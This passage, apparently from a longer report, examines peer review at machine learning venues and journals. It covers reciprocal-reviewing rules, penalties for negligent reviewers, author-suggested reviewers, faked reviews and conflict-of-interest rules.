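The more convincing part of this argument is that the one-paper rule would save little. By Xing and Brian's count, it would have blocked less than 8.7% of the 2026 submissions, since each newcomer could still submit one paper. The claim that the rule selects no better depends more on the model, in which newcomers are as able as everyone else and authors with a past acceptance are only slightly better than those without. If newcomers' papers are weaker on average, the rule does less harm than the simulation suggests. ICLR's acceptance figures suggest they are weaker, but those figures cover the mixed group of papers.

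CVPR 2027 also limits each author to 25 papers, and ACL Rolling Review is considering limits for the first time.

### Do experienced reviewers write better reviews?

In the best experiment on this, Stelmakh and colleagues recruited reviewers for ICML 2020 whom the conference would mostly have turned away. They invited master's and junior PhD students at five leading US universities to apply, and 200 did. Of these, 187 received one of 19 unpublished papers to review, and 134 finished their reviews. The papers' authors and the research team rated the reviews, and the 52 people whose reviews impressed every evaluator joined ICML's reviewers. Only 12% of them met ICML's publication and reviewing requirements for self-nominated reviewers.

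Each newcomer was the fourth reviewer on three papers and could ask a senior researcher questions. The organisers sent them examples and extra reminders, and asked them to fix common faults in their first drafts, such as comments about the authors instead of the paper. Area chairs later rated the reviews without knowing which group each reviewer was in.

| Measure | 52 selected novices | Main pool of 3,012 |
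|---|---|---|
| Review quality, rated by area chairs from 1 to 3 | 2.26 | 2.08 |
| Average length of a review, in characters | 4,759 | 2,858 |
| Reviewers with a review in by the first extended deadline | 92% | 81% |
| Reviews updated after the rebuttal | 61% | 43% |
| Own expertise, self-rated from 1 to 4 | 2.83 | 2.98 |
| Average score given to papers, from 1 to 6 | 3.34 | 3.25 |

All the differences except the last are statistically significant, so the novices wrote better-rated reviews despite reporting less expertise. They showed no sign of being harsher. They also did better than the 305 main-pool reviewers from the same five universities, so their universities do not explain the result.

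But these novices were the best 52 of 134, and they had mentors and about half the usual load. Their papers were also closer to their own work, with an average text similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.77 in the main pool. Area chairs may simply have preferred longer reviews. The experiment therefore supports testing and training novices, but it provides little evidence about students whom co-authors nominate to satisfy a rule.

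Other comparisons show small differences. In ICML's main pool, reviewers invited by the chairs, who were generally more senior, averaged 2.11 for quality, while self-nominated reviewers, who were mostly junior, averaged 2.02. Stelmakh and colleagues also describe two analyses by other conferences. At NIPS 2016, reviewers recruited through submissions scored papers much like invited reviewers did, though slightly more harshly on clarity. At NeurIPS 2020, area chairs rated the reviews of people recruited this way only marginally lower than those of invited reviewers. In the 2020 analysis, people reviewing for their first big machine learning conference also wrote better reviews than those who had done it before. Perhaps people put more effort into their first reviews, which could also explain part of the ICML result.

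At the ALMA observatory, astronomers who apply for telescope time review one another's proposals. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) reports that reviews by students and postdoctoral researchers received about the same quality ratings as those by senior researchers. In an earlier astronomy experiment, researchers had concluded that graduate students could not give very useful comments. At ALMA, reviewers who knew little about a proposal's topic also got ratings similar to those of specialists. Either specialist knowledge matters little for judging a short proposal, or the ratings don't reflect what non-specialists miss. A non-specialist could miss more in a machine learning paper with a long proof or a flawed experiment.

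Willingness may matter more than seniority. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026), a position paper, calls drafting every eligible author a "slow-acting poison", because the policy assumes that all of them are able and willing to review well. From July 2025, ACL Rolling Review let authors ask for an exemption if they had the required publications but their work was too specialised for them to review general submissions. The position paper recommends sensible exemptions and a way to call on extra volunteers. Its case is an argument about incentives, however, and the NeurIPS 2020 comparison suggests that the loss of quality was small then, before conferences drafted authors on today's scale.

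### Penalties for missing and negligent reviews

In 2025, NeurIPS began withholding reviews from authors who had not finished reviewing other people's papers. It borrowed the idea from KDD, a data-mining conference. Koniusz and colleagues explain that a late reviewer and all their co-authors could lose access to the reviews of their own papers for the first five days of the rebuttal period, which would leave them two days to respond.

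NeurIPS can reject a reviewer's own papers for gross negligence, such as submitting a placeholder review and refusing to improve it. CVPR had done this in 2025, rejecting 19 papers it would otherwise have accepted. NeurIPS reversed decisions in 11 cases that year because a co-author had been grossly negligent.

The other venues have similar rules. ICML may reject the papers of anyone who reviews late or very badly, even if they were not a designated reviewer. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, extends this rule to area chairs. ICLR may reject the papers of authors who have three or more submissions and fail to finish their reviews by the rebuttal. ACL Rolling Review bars offenders and their co-authors from the next round. The offences are missing deadlines without warning, writing extremely short reviews and seriously breaching its rules on tone or language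 models.

In 2026 NeurIPS extended both penalties to area chairs. Area chairs who are also authors cannot see the reviews of their own papers until they submit their meta-reviews or until two days before the rebuttal period ends, whichever comes first. If an area chair writes very poor meta-reviews or fails to engage with reviewers despite help from a senior area chair, NeurIPS may reject their papers or ban them from future conferences after the scientific integrity chair and ethics board review the case.

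These penalties also punish co-authors who did nothing wrong. Suppose an author with eight ICLR papers has a 5% chance of failing to finish their reviews, and ICLR rejects all eight if that happens. The expected loss is $8 \times 0.05 = 0.4$ papers, the same as if each paper faced a separate 5% risk. But the variance of the loss is eight times as large, because the penalty rejects either all eight papers or none. Xing and Brian found 899 submissions from 2026 whose only qualified author had three or more papers. The co-authors on those submissions could not replace that person after the abstract deadline. NeurIPS at least tells each paper's authors which of them are reviewers, so that they can press one another to finish.

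It is hard to tell how well the penalties work. NeurIPS called its 2025 pilot successful, but 11 reversals among 21,575 submissions could mean either that the threat worked or that the organisers rarely carried it out.

### Whom sanctions exclude

The foundation that runs NeurIPS is based in the United States and must follow US sanctions law. On March 23, 2026, it published a handbook that appeared to bar a much wider group than before. The handbook linked to a government search tool that included many Chinese companies, such as Huawei and SenseTime. The policy covered reviewing and editing as well as submitting papers, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

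The China Association for Science and Technology stopped funding travel to the conference, and some researchers elsewhere joined the protest. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced that she would not review for NeurIPS that year.

NeurIPS withdrew the policy after four days. It apologised and blamed a misunderstanding between its foundation and its lawyers (NeurIPS, 2026). Baptista reported for Reuters that the restriction on submissions now applies only to people and organisations on the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, which the government often uses against militants and drug traffickers. Authors who work for companies under other US trade restrictions can still submit. The current handbook does not explain this and only refers readers to US State Department guidelines.

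Xuan welcomed the clarification but still objected to US control over academic publishing. The effects lasted longer in China. Some scientists declined invitations to help oversee the review, and the association continued to say that it would not count NeurIPS 2026 papers when assessing researchers, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). China had overtaken the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS the year before, so the conference could lose many reviewers as well as authors if researchers there boycotted it. Total submissions still rose by 42%, but we can't tell from that figure how many Chinese researchers stayed away.

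## What happens when authors suggest their own reviewers?

Authors usually know who else works on their subject, so an editor who needs a specialist reviewer can ask them for names. Many scientific journals do this with every submission. In machine learning, JMLR asks authors to suggest both reviewers and action editors, TMLR asks only for action editors, and the large conferences ask for neither.

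JMLR asks authors to suggest several action editors because the popular ones are often busy. Authors may not suggest family, close friends or anyone they have worked with in the past three years, and they may never suggest a graduate supervisor or student. TMLR emails authors after submission to ask which action editors would suit the paper. According to TMLR's *guidelines for action editors*, the editor then picks at least three reviewers and can draw on a pool of people who have already agreed to review for the journal. Other researchers may volunteer to review, and the editor decides whether to accept them.

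The evidence on how author-suggested reviewers behave comes from medicine, biology, neuroscience, atmospheric science and physics. None of the studies below covers a machine learning venue.

### The case for asking authors

In a 1995 editorial, Tonks, an assistant editor at the medical journal BMJ, argued for letting authors suggest reviewers. *Do Author-Suggested Reviewers Rate Submissions More Favorably than Editor-Suggested Reviewers?* (Bornmann and Daniel, 2010) recounts Tonks's reasons: authors often know better than a general editor who can give a balanced opinion on a narrow subject, and their suggestions introduce the journal to young, active researchers. Tonks also acknowledged the worry that friends and colleagues would endorse each other's work.

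Schwartz, Markel and colleagues (2026), writing as editors in *Ten simple rules for suggesting reviewers during a paper submission*, encourage authors to suggest names because editors find it increasingly hard to recruit qualified reviewers.

Suggestions may save the editor time searching for reviewers, but the reviewers themselves are no faster. Acuna, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts much more favorably*, studied the neuroscience section of PLOS ONE, a very large journal. Suggested reviewers took 12.6 days on average, and editor-chosen reviewers took 12.8. Suggested reviewers were also less likely to accept an invitation (46% compared with 59%), although *Suggesting reviewers*, an editor's guide for authors, cites a 2018 study by Liang that found the opposite. Acuna and colleagues had no data on how long editors spent searching.

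Software can also save editors time when they look for reviewers. In *Enhancing peer review efficiency*, twenty journal editors assessed an AI system's suggestions for one manuscript. The suggestions overlapped with the editors' own choices by 42%, and the editors judged 37% of the additional names suitable. The system reduced selection time by 73%. The test was small, with only one manuscript, but machine learning conferences have relied on automated matching for years, so they need authors' suggestions less than a journal whose editors search by hand.

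### What suggested reviewers recommend

Comparing suggested and editor-chosen reviewers is fairest when both have judged the same paper. In *Are reviewers suggested by authors as good as those chosen by editors?*, Wager, Parkin and Tamber (2006) examined 100 recent submissions to BioMed Central (BMC) medical journals, each with one reviewer of each kind. BMC required authors to suggest four people and told them to leave out recent co-authors and colleagues at the same institution. Authors and reviewers knew each other's names.

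Schroter, Tite and colleagues (2006), in *Differences in review quality and recommendations for publication*, collected 788 reviews of 329 papers at ten medical journals. Editors chose reviewers as usual. If they chose no one from the author's list of suggested reviewers, a journal administrator invited people from it in order until one agreed.

*Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports* (Kowalczuk, Dudbridge and colleagues, 2015) examined 800 reviewer reports from three BMC journals. For BMC Infectious Diseases and BMC Microbiology, it used 200 papers that each had one author-suggested reviewer and one chosen another way. The Journal of Inflammation had too few such papers, so there the study compared reports on different papers.

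Bornmann and Daniel studied Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics, which publishes reviewers' comments online. Of the 552 papers in their sample, 135 had a matched pair of reviewers. Acuna and colleagues studied 7,965 papers from 2011 and 2012, including 2,488 with both kinds of reviewer. The newest data come from AIP Publishing's *Integrity in Peer Review*, which analyzed more than 35,000 submissions to 37 journals between January 2024 and June 2025. The publisher presented it at a research integrity conference in 2026.

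The table shows what the two kinds of reviewer recommended for the same papers.

| Study | Papers with both kinds | Suggested reviewers | Editor-chosen reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager and colleagues | 100 | 47% accept, 10% reject | 35% accept, 23% reject |
| Schroter and colleagues | 329, not all with recommendations | 57% accept, 13% reject | 46% accept, 24% reject |
| Bornmann and Daniel | 135 | more favourable on 22% of papers | more favourable on 11% of papers |
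| Acuna and colleagues | 2,488 | 0.22 of a step more favourable | – |
| AIP Publishing | – | 12% reject | 18% reject |

The steps in the PLOS ONE study are, in order, rejection, major revision, minor revision and acceptance. We would see a difference of 0.22 if about one suggested reviewer in five were a full step more favorable and the rest were no different.

Kowalczuk and colleagues also found that suggested reviewers were more favourable than other reviewers at all three journals. At the two journals with matched pairs, about two-thirds of the suggested reviewers recommended acceptance and 2% to 5% recommended rejection.

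Most of the evidence over two decades shows that suggested reviewers are more favorable than other reviewers, but the gap is moderate. At Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics, the two kinds of reviewer made the same recommendation on 67% of the papers they both reviewed. *How many submissions does it take to discover friendly suggested reviewers?* (Pessoa and Pressé, 2022) also cites two exceptions: a 2011 study at a kidney medicine journal that found no significant difference between their reports on the same submission, and another paper in which the gap disappeared in some fields.

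### Whether the reviews are any worse

The first three studies scored reviews with the Review Quality Instrument, a set of questions answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Raters judge, for example, whether the reviewer discussed the paper's originality, identified the strengths and weaknesses of its methods and supported criticisms with evidence. The raters in these studies did not know which reviewers the authors had suggested.

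Suggested reviewers write reviews about as thorough as those by reviewers the editor chooses. Wager and colleagues found average scores of 2.24 for suggested reviewers and 2.34 for editor-chosen ones, and had decided in advance that only a difference of 0.4 or more would matter to an editor. Schroter and colleagues found averages of 2.58 and 2.64, with a margin of error that rules out a deficit larger than 0.15 for suggested reviewers. All four averages are below the middle of the scale. Kowalczuk and colleagues also found no reliable difference between the groups.

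PLOS ONE is a partial exception. Its editors could rate reviews from 0 to 100, and they rated those by suggested reviewers lower than those by reviewers they had picked themselves, including on about 800 papers where they had rated both kinds. But the difference was small (about an eighth of a standard deviation), and the editors knew which reviewers they had picked, which Acuna and colleagues think probably raised those reviewers' ratings.

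Thorough reviews can still be wrong. Kowalczuk and colleagues point out that the instrument does not measure whether a criticism is valid or whether the reviewer spotted the paper's flaws, and that judging either would take specialist knowledge. A reviewer could discuss the methods at length, miss the error that invalidates them and still score well.

### From recommendation to decision

A lenient recommendation matters only if the editor acts on it. In the Wager study, the gap disappeared after authors responded to the reviews, when 65 suggested and 66 editor-chosen reviewers recommended acceptance. The editor-chosen reviewers were more sceptical at first, but the revisions or replies apparently satisfied many of them.

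Schroter and colleagues looked at 106 papers on which author-suggested and editor-chosen reviewers disagreed. The final decision matched the suggested reviewers' preference on 54 and the editor-chosen reviewers' on 52. The split was almost even, but the decision matched the harsher reviewers' preference on 69 of the 106 papers, whichever kind of reviewer they were. The journals were selective, and one unfavourable review was often enough to get a paper rejected.

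At the two BMC journals with matched pairs, the reviewer the authors had not suggested predicted the decision better. Kowalczuk and colleagues propose that editors gave these reviews more weight, consciously or not. A simpler possible explanation is that suggested reviewers, who recommend rejection only 2% to 5% of the time, cannot predict many rejections, even if the editor takes every review equally seriously. At the Journal of Inflammation, neither kind of reviewer predicted the decision significantly better.

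These results come largely from papers with at least one editor-chosen reviewer who could act as a counterweight. Acceptance rates differ much more when we compare papers by who reviewed them:

| Reviewers | PLOS ONE neuroscience, 2011–2012 | AIP journals, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Only author-suggested | 89% accepted | 89% accepted |
| Both kinds | 79% | 78% |
| Only editor-chosen | 67% | 61% |

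The gaps of 22 and 28 percentage points in the table compare different papers, so they don't measure how much suggested reviewers improve a paper's chances. The same-paper figures from AIP Publishing allow a rough estimate of how much leniency could explain. If each paper has two reviewers who decide independently, and is rejected when either recommends it, two suggested reviewers who each reject 12% of papers would accept $0.88^2 = 77\%$. Two editor-chosen reviewers who each reject 18% would accept $0.82^2 = 67\%$. The gap is 10 points, compared with 28 in the table. Editors also consider requests for major revision, so the true effect could be larger, but differences between the papers probably explain a good part of the 28 points.

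Such differences could easily arise. An editor might use the suggested reviewers for a paper that looks safe, but search harder for reviewers of a doubtful one. Suggested reviewers might decline weak papers, leaving the editor to find someone else. And when a paper goes through several rounds, the editor has more chances to add a reviewer of their own choice.

AIP Publishing found no relationship between a journal's acceptance rate and how often it used suggested reviewers. This makes it less likely that lenient journals produce the pattern, but editors within a journal may still differ in how lenient they are.

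### Friends, allies or experts?

Suggested reviewers could be more favourable because authors name their friends. Authors might also name people from their own school of thought, who like this type of work regardless of who wrote it. They might name better-matched experts, who see merits that a reviewer from a neighbouring field misses. Editors may also, as noted above, use the suggestions for better papers.

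The last of these cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap remains when both kinds of reviewer read the same manuscript. At PLOS ONE, the gap was 0.36 of a step across all papers and 0.22 on papers with both kinds of reviewer, so perhaps 40% of the overall gap came from differences between papers. This estimate is rough because editors did not choose at random which papers got both.

Bornmann and Daniel addressed the same problem across all 552 papers in their study by controlling for the citations each paper received in the following three years. The odds of a worse rating were still 30% to 42% lower if the authors had suggested the reviewer. But citations are a poor measure of quality, so this only partly adjusts for differences between papers.

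Editors also choose whom to invite from the author's list, and might pick the most agreeable or the most independent people. Administrators in the Schroter study removed this choice by inviting people in order from the top of the list. But they obtained only 52 of the 366 reviews by suggested reviewers, so editors had still chosen most of the suggested reviewers in the sample.

None of these designs can separate friends, allies and experts, because all three would rate the same paper higher than an outsider would. A few clues help tell them apart.

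Friendship may explain why suggested reviewers are more lenient, because authors tend to name closer colleagues. If so, reviewers should be more lenient when the authors will learn who they are. The odds that a suggested reviewer recommended acceptance were about 12 times those for an editor-chosen reviewer at the BMJ, where authors saw the reviewers' names, and 1.6 times at the other journals in the study. But the BMJ estimate is imprecise and could be anywhere from 1.6 to 96. Kowalczuk and colleagues, with larger samples, found the same leniency whether or not authors saw the reviewers' names.

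On 24 papers in the Bornmann and Daniel study, the suggested reviewer and the other reviewer gave identical ratings for significance, scientific quality and presentation. The suggested reviewer made the more favourable final recommendation on three of these papers, and the other reviewer did so on none. This leniency fits friendship or sympathy better than superior insight into the work, but three papers are too few to show much.

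Some guidance openly advises authors to choose reviewers by school of thought. *Author Guide for Addressing Animal Methods Bias in Publishing*, which is for scientists who worry that reviewers will demand animal experiments, recommends suggesting reviewers partly to avoid "animal-biased" ones. The suggested reviewer may never have met the authors, and may be right that the animal experiment is unnecessary. Rules against suggesting co-authors and colleagues don't stop authors from choosing reviewers who share their views.

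Schroter and colleagues thought expertise was a more plausible explanation than personal favour. They suggested that authors name people who recognise the importance of the work, while reviewers chosen by an editor may be less interested in the subject or even want the paper rejected. They did not test this. Better-matched experts should presumably write more detailed reviews, but the blinded quality ratings don't show that they did. They should also find fatal flaws more quickly, and therefore be harsher on bad papers. No study could check this, because none had an independent record of which papers were sound.

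Seniority does not seem to explain the gap. Suggested reviewers at PLOS ONE had somewhat longer records of highly cited work, but more senior reviewers gave slightly lower scores, and the gap remained after Acuna and colleagues controlled for seniority.

Bornmann and Daniel conclude that only an experiment that randomly assigns papers to suggested or editor-chosen reviewers could establish bias. Such an experiment would settle whether suggested reviewers are more lenient. To find out why, the experimenters would also have to hide the authors' names from some reviewers, which should weaken the effect of friendship but not of a shared school of thought. They would also have to use papers whose errors they already knew.

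### What an endorsement is worth

The explanation matters because it determines how much an editor should learn from a favourable review. The following numbers are invented. Suppose 40% of submissions are sound. Suggested reviewers endorse 80% of sound papers and 60% of unsound ones. Independent reviewers endorse 60% of sound papers and 25% of unsound ones. Let $p$ be the editor's belief that a paper is sound before reading the review, $s$ the share of sound papers that this kind of reviewer endorses and $u$ the share of unsound ones. By Bayes' rule, the belief after an endorsement is

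$$\frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,u}.$$

For a suggested reviewer this is $0.32/(0.32+0.36) = 47\%$, and for an independent one $0.24/(0.24+0.15) = 62\%$. The suggested reviewer's approval raises the editor's estimate only slightly from 40%, because that reviewer approves of most papers.

The same calculation gives the editor's belief after other combinations of reviews, if the reviewers judge independently:

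| Reviews received (invented example) | Belief that the paper is sound |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| One suggested reviewer endorses | 47% |
| Two suggested reviewers endorse | 54% |
| One independent reviewer endorses | 62% |
| One of each kind endorses | 68% |
| Suggested reviewer endorses, independent reviewer rejects | 32% |
| One suggested reviewer rejects | 25% |
| One independent reviewer rejects | 26% |

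Two endorsements from suggested reviewers are worth less than one from an independent reviewer, but a rejection from a suggested reviewer is at least as informative as one from anybody else. To allow for this, an editor has to know where each reviewer came from and do more than count votes.

The suggested reviewers in this invented example endorse 68% of all papers and the independent ones 39%, a much wider gap than the studies found. With a realistic gap, suggested reviewers could deserve either more or less weight than independent ones. Imagine that they endorse 47% of papers overall, as Wager and colleagues observed in the first round. If they endorse 80% of sound papers and 25% of unsound ones, they are better experts and deserve more weight, because one endorsement raises the editor's belief that a paper is sound to 68%. If they endorse 65% of sound papers and 35% of unsound ones, they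 are only more lenient and deserve less weight, because an endorsement raises that belief to just 55%. An editor could not distinguish these cases from the overall endorsement rate alone.

### Asking for someone to be excluded

Many journals also let authors name people they don't want to review their paper. At PLOS ONE, authors did this for 24% of the papers in the study. Editors almost always complied, inviting someone the authors had opposed for only 78 of these 1,902 papers (4%).

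The few opposed reviewers who submitted reports were much harsher than editor-chosen reviewers. On 42 papers that had both, the opposed reviewers scored the paper 0.80 of a step lower, nearly four times the gap between suggested and editor-chosen reviewers. Editors accepted 69% of the roughly 50 papers with an opposed reviewer and 67% of those with only editor-chosen reviewers, but the sample is too small to rule out a large effect on acceptance.

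These authors evidently knew who would dislike their work. They may have correctly identified rivals with a grudge, or the people most likely to find the mistakes. Unless the authors give a reason, an editor has little evidence for deciding which is true. In a field with six specialists, excluding two removes a third of the people who could check the paper.

*Suggesting reviewers* reports that some journals have found papers more likely to be accepted when their authors exclude a reviewer. According to the guide, the journals' results may vary because their editorial policies differ. Authors who know their field well enough to name an opponent may also just write better papers.

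### Can authors find out who is friendly?

Reviewers at most journals are anonymous, so authors cannot look up who reviewed them favorably. Pessoa and Pressé simulated how long an author would take to infer which reviewers are friendly. The simulated author has ten possible reviewers, five friends and five rivals, and suggests three at random with each paper. The editor uses one of the three and adds an unconnected second reviewer. The author sees only how many of the two reviews are positive and updates the probability that each of the ten is a friend.

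In the simplest version, friends always approve, rivals never do, and the second reviewer effectively approves at random half the time. Even then, the author needs about 70 submissions to identify three apparent friends with 95% confidence in each.

The second version gives each paper a quality $q$ between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that a neutral reviewer approves it. Friends and rivals both judge the paper twice. A friend approves it if at least one judgment is positive, which has probability $1-(1-q)^2$. A rival approves it only if both are positive, which has probability $q^2$. For a paper with $q = 0.5$, a friend approves 75% of the time, a neutral reviewer 50% and a rival 25%. The author now needs about 400 submissions, or 40 years at ten papers a year. If nine of the ten reviewers are friends, just under 200 submissions are enough.

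Pessoa and Pressé's model supports the claim that authors cannot identify friendly reviewers from the number of positive reviews alone. This is narrower than their conclusion that journals can safely let authors suggest reviewers. Real authors also know who shared an office with them, who praises their work at conferences and who has spent ten years attacking their method. The PLOS ONE data on opposed reviewers suggest that authors use this information quite accurately. An author with nine friends on a list of ten also doesn't need to identify them, since almost any reviewer they suggest will be a friend. The simulation leaves out fraud and secret agreements.

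### Reviewers who did not exist

In the worst abuses of author suggestions, authors reviewed their own papers. An author would suggest a real or invented expert and give an email address that the author controlled. The journal sent its invitation to that address, and the author replied with a favourable review.

In 2014 the publisher SAGE retracted 60 papers from the Journal of Vibration and Control after uncovering a network of false and stolen reviewer identities. BMC retracted 43 papers over faked reviews in 2015, and Springer retracted 107 from the cancer journal Tumor Biology in 2017. PLOS ONE stopped taking authors' suggestions for reviewers in 2014.

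Fake reviewers cannot have been common at PLOS ONE, which makes them a less likely explanation for why suggested reviewers were so favourable in the older data. Someone reviewing their own paper would accept nearly every invitation and have little reason to take as long as other reviewers. The suggested reviewers at PLOS ONE turned down more invitations than the editor-chosen ones and took about the same time.

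An editor can avoid being fooled by a fake reviewer address by finding the real one independently. TMLR's reviewers also have OpenReview profiles, and the journal tells action editors not to accept volunteers whose profile is incomplete, out of date or based only on an unrecognisable personal email address. This guards against obvious fakes, but a real person with a proper profile can still be doing the author a favour.

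### What carries over to machine learning

JMLR is the closest match to the journals in these studies, because an editor chooses from the author's suggestions and the reviewers can see who wrote the paper. Its action editors can probably expect suggested reviewers to be as thorough as others but somewhat kinder in their recommendations. Since each paper normally gets three reviewers, an editor can choose one of the author's suggestions for expertise and find the other two elsewhere. Bornmann and Daniel recommend more than one editor-chosen reviewer for each paper that has a suggested one. Wager and colleagues add that a journal should keep the proportion the same for every paper, so that no author gets a more lenient panel. The Alignment Journal, which publishes AI safety research, limits its use of suggested reviewers.

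The effect could well be larger at JMLR than at PLOS ONE. PLOS ONE asks reviewers only whether the work is technically sound and accurately reported. JMLR also asks whether the advance matters, a judgment that depends more on taste. Acuna and colleagues expect more leniency where reviewers apply such subjective criteria, although they had data from only one journal.

TMLR's criteria are closer to those of PLOS ONE: the evidence must support the claims, and some of the journal's readers must be interested. It also hides authors' names from reviewers, which should make personal favours harder. But authors suggest the action editor, who picks all the reviewers and makes the decision, so a sympathetic editor could affect the outcome more than one sympathetic reviewer. None of the studies looked at suggested editors, so they cannot show whether this happens. Authors can only suggest editors the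 journal has already appointed, which prevents them from inventing identities and limits their search for a sympathetic editor.

The conferences would face a harder problem if they asked authors to suggest reviewers. Their area chairs already have little time to check assignments, so they could hardly balance suggested reviewers against others on every paper. ICML also accepts about 27% of its papers, while PLOS ONE accepted 73% of those in the study. When most papers are rejected, slightly higher scores can get many borderline ones accepted, and each of these displaces another paper if the conference has a fixed number of places.

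Conferences can get some of the benefit with less of the risk by using authors' suggestions to enlarge the reviewer pool, as NIPS 2016 did. If a conference then assigns papers with its usual matching software, and bars new recruits from reviewing papers by whoever suggested them, it gains specialists without letting authors choose their own reviewers. But a paper on a very narrow topic might then not be reviewed by the one new recruit who understands it.

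## What counts as a conflict of interest, and what do the rules miss?

Reviewers who know a paper's subject well often know its authors too, so every venue bars some of the people best able to judge a paper. Large conferences recognise two types of conflict of interest. In a domain conflict, the reviewer and an author share an institution, which software identifies by its internet domain, such as mit.edu. A personal conflict is a tie between the two individuals.

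### How the definitions differ

Most venues consider the same few ties: employers, joint work, supervision and close personal relationships. They differ in how long each tie counts as a conflict and in what they treat as joint work. The table compares the current rules of NeurIPS, ICML and JMLR with those of ACL Rolling Review and SIGGRAPH Asia, a large computer graphics conference. ACL Rolling Review uses the policy of its parent body, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which last updated it in July 2026. The SIGGRAPH Asia entries come from its *Conflict of Interest Rules for Authors*.

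| Venue | Shared employer | Joint work | Supervisor and student | Family and friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Last three years | Research articles, last three years | PhD, no time limit given | Family or close personal relationship |
| ICML 2026 | Last three years | Current, frequent or recent (last three years) | PhD, no time limit given | Family or close personal relationship |
| JMLR | Not on its list | Any collaboration, last three years | Graduate, for life | Family or close friend |
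| ACL | Current | Any collaboration, last five years | Last five years | Not named, but a general clause covers any source of bias |
| SIGGRAPH Asia 2026 | Current | Usually a paper or grant proposal, last three years | Master's or PhD, for life if PhD | Close personal relationship |

Someone who finished a doctorate in 2019 and has not worked with their supervisor since could review that supervisor's paper for ACL Rolling Review in 2026, but never for JMLR.

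In 2025, NeurIPS asked people to declare domain conflicts, which cover everyone at an institution, "judiciously" and to record internships as personal conflicts. Its 2026 handbook asks for every affiliation, including sabbaticals and consulting for 20% of one's time. ICML kept the older wording. Under the NeurIPS rules, a professor who advises a company one day a week therefore has a conflict with all its staff, but under ICML's rules the professor could reasonably declare only direct collaborators there.

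NeurIPS doesn't count perspective pieces as joint work. SIGGRAPH Asia leaves out survey papers, jointly taught courses and chairing a conference together. TMLR has the broadest rule, which counts any person or institution that a reviewer has collaborated with in the past three years. Read literally, it would bar a reviewer who wrote one paper with a Google researcher in that time from reviewing any paper by anyone at Google.

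SIGGRAPH Asia also tells authors to consider how a tie would look to others. It says staff at Microsoft's research labs in Seattle and Beijing should not review each other's papers because people would see both labs as Microsoft, even though they are in some ways further apart than Berkeley and MIT.

Some conflicts are too private for a public profile. A researcher who has accused a former colleague of harassment, for instance, may not want to list that person publicly. NeurIPS and ICML let people declare a conflict that only the program chairs can see, even if it fits none of the standard categories. If the chairs doubt the conflict, they can ask the Ethics and Grievances committee at NeurIPS or the integrity chair at ICML to investigate confidentially.

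The rules also apply to the people who run the review. If an area chair has a conflict with a paper, ACL prefers to move the paper to another area. Because so many researchers now work together, the paper can stay if another chair in that area can handle it and the conflicted chair cannot see the reviews. If program chairs submit papers to their own ACL conference, an independently appointed chair must handle them, and the papers cannot win awards. ACL also requires the complete author list at submission, because a team could otherwise add an author whose friend had already reviewed the paper.

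### How profiles become barred pairs

According to OpenReview's guide, *How to setup paper matching by calculating affinity scores and conflicts*, the software looks for conflicts by collecting each author's and reviewer's institutional domains, declared contacts and publications on the site. It ignores common email providers such as gmail.com, which would otherwise create conflicts between strangers. If a reviewer shares an institution or a publication with any of a paper's authors, the software records a conflict, and the assignment program cannot assign that reviewer to the paper.

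Program chairs choose one of two standard policies, Default or NeurIPS, or write their own, as *How to create your own Conflict Policy* explains. They also choose how many years to look back. The standard setting has no limit, so someone who left a company ten years ago has a conflict with someone who has just joined it. A five-year limit would remove that conflict.

The Default policy uses the domains of all a person's email addresses to identify conflicts. The addresses have no dates, so an old university address can create a conflict with that university long after the person has left. The NeurIPS policy avoids most of these outdated conflicts by using email addresses only if the rest of the profile lists no institution. It also ignores internships, so a former intern can review papers from the company's other teams but must declare any collaborators they never published with.

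The software can be cruder than the written rules. For example, the guide describes no step that separates perspective pieces from research articles, so the software may still flag two people who co-signed a perspective piece as having a conflict at NeurIPS unless the organisers correct for this.

All of this depends on accurate profiles. Suppose a reviewer moved from a university to a company in March and has not updated their profile. The software will still bar them from reviewing their old university's papers, and may assign them a paper by a current colleague. It can also miss a conflict between two colleagues with current profiles if they enter different domains for the same employer, so MLSys, a conference on machine learning systems, tells authors to enter both fb.com and facebook.com. NeurIPS can impose sanctions on reviewers whose profiles are out of date.

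New authors are harder to check for conflicts because they have few publications to compare. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) reports that 38% of its May 2026 submissions came from authors with no available publication record. Some co-authors could previously register with just an email address, but since October all have needed a full profile with an ORCiD, a permanent identifier for researchers. This makes existing publications easier to find, but a first-time author's friends and mentors still won't show up unless someone declares them.

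In *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences*, Leyton-Brown, Mausam and colleagues (2022) measured how much people leave out. They ran AAAI 2021 and checked its participants against DBLP, a public database of computer science publications. They also guessed who had supervised whom, treating someone as a reviewer's supervisor if that person had started publishing at least five years before the reviewer, had at least ten more papers and had co-authored at least three of the reviewer's first ten.

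The conference found 2,674,372 conflicts. Of these, 2.8% (about 75,000) were unreported co-authorships, and another 0.8% were inferred ties between supervisors and students or between students of the same supervisor. Still, 79% of submissions gained at least one conflict that the ordinary checks would have missed. Some of the inferred ties were probably wrong, and Leyton-Brown and colleagues accepted this because most papers had plenty of other reviewers.

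Double-blind review makes it harder to catch conflicts that the rules miss, because reviewers who cannot see the authors' names cannot easily report a tie to them. *PACMan2* (2023), which describes software for managing telescope proposals, calls this an unfortunate side effect of anonymity. Area chairs can't catch these conflicts either. ACL Rolling Review's *Declaring A Conflict Of Interest* (2022) explains that its editors do not know who the authors are and would be unlikely to know their ties anyway.

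Reviewers can still sometimes guess who wrote an anonymous submission. At the ALMA observatory, where proposals were also anonymous, reviewers reported another 251 conflicts after the automatic checks, in 1.7% of 14,970 assignments. The organisers accepted 192 of them, according to *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022). The software missed at least that many, since the count excludes conflicts that reviewers didn't recognise or chose not to report.

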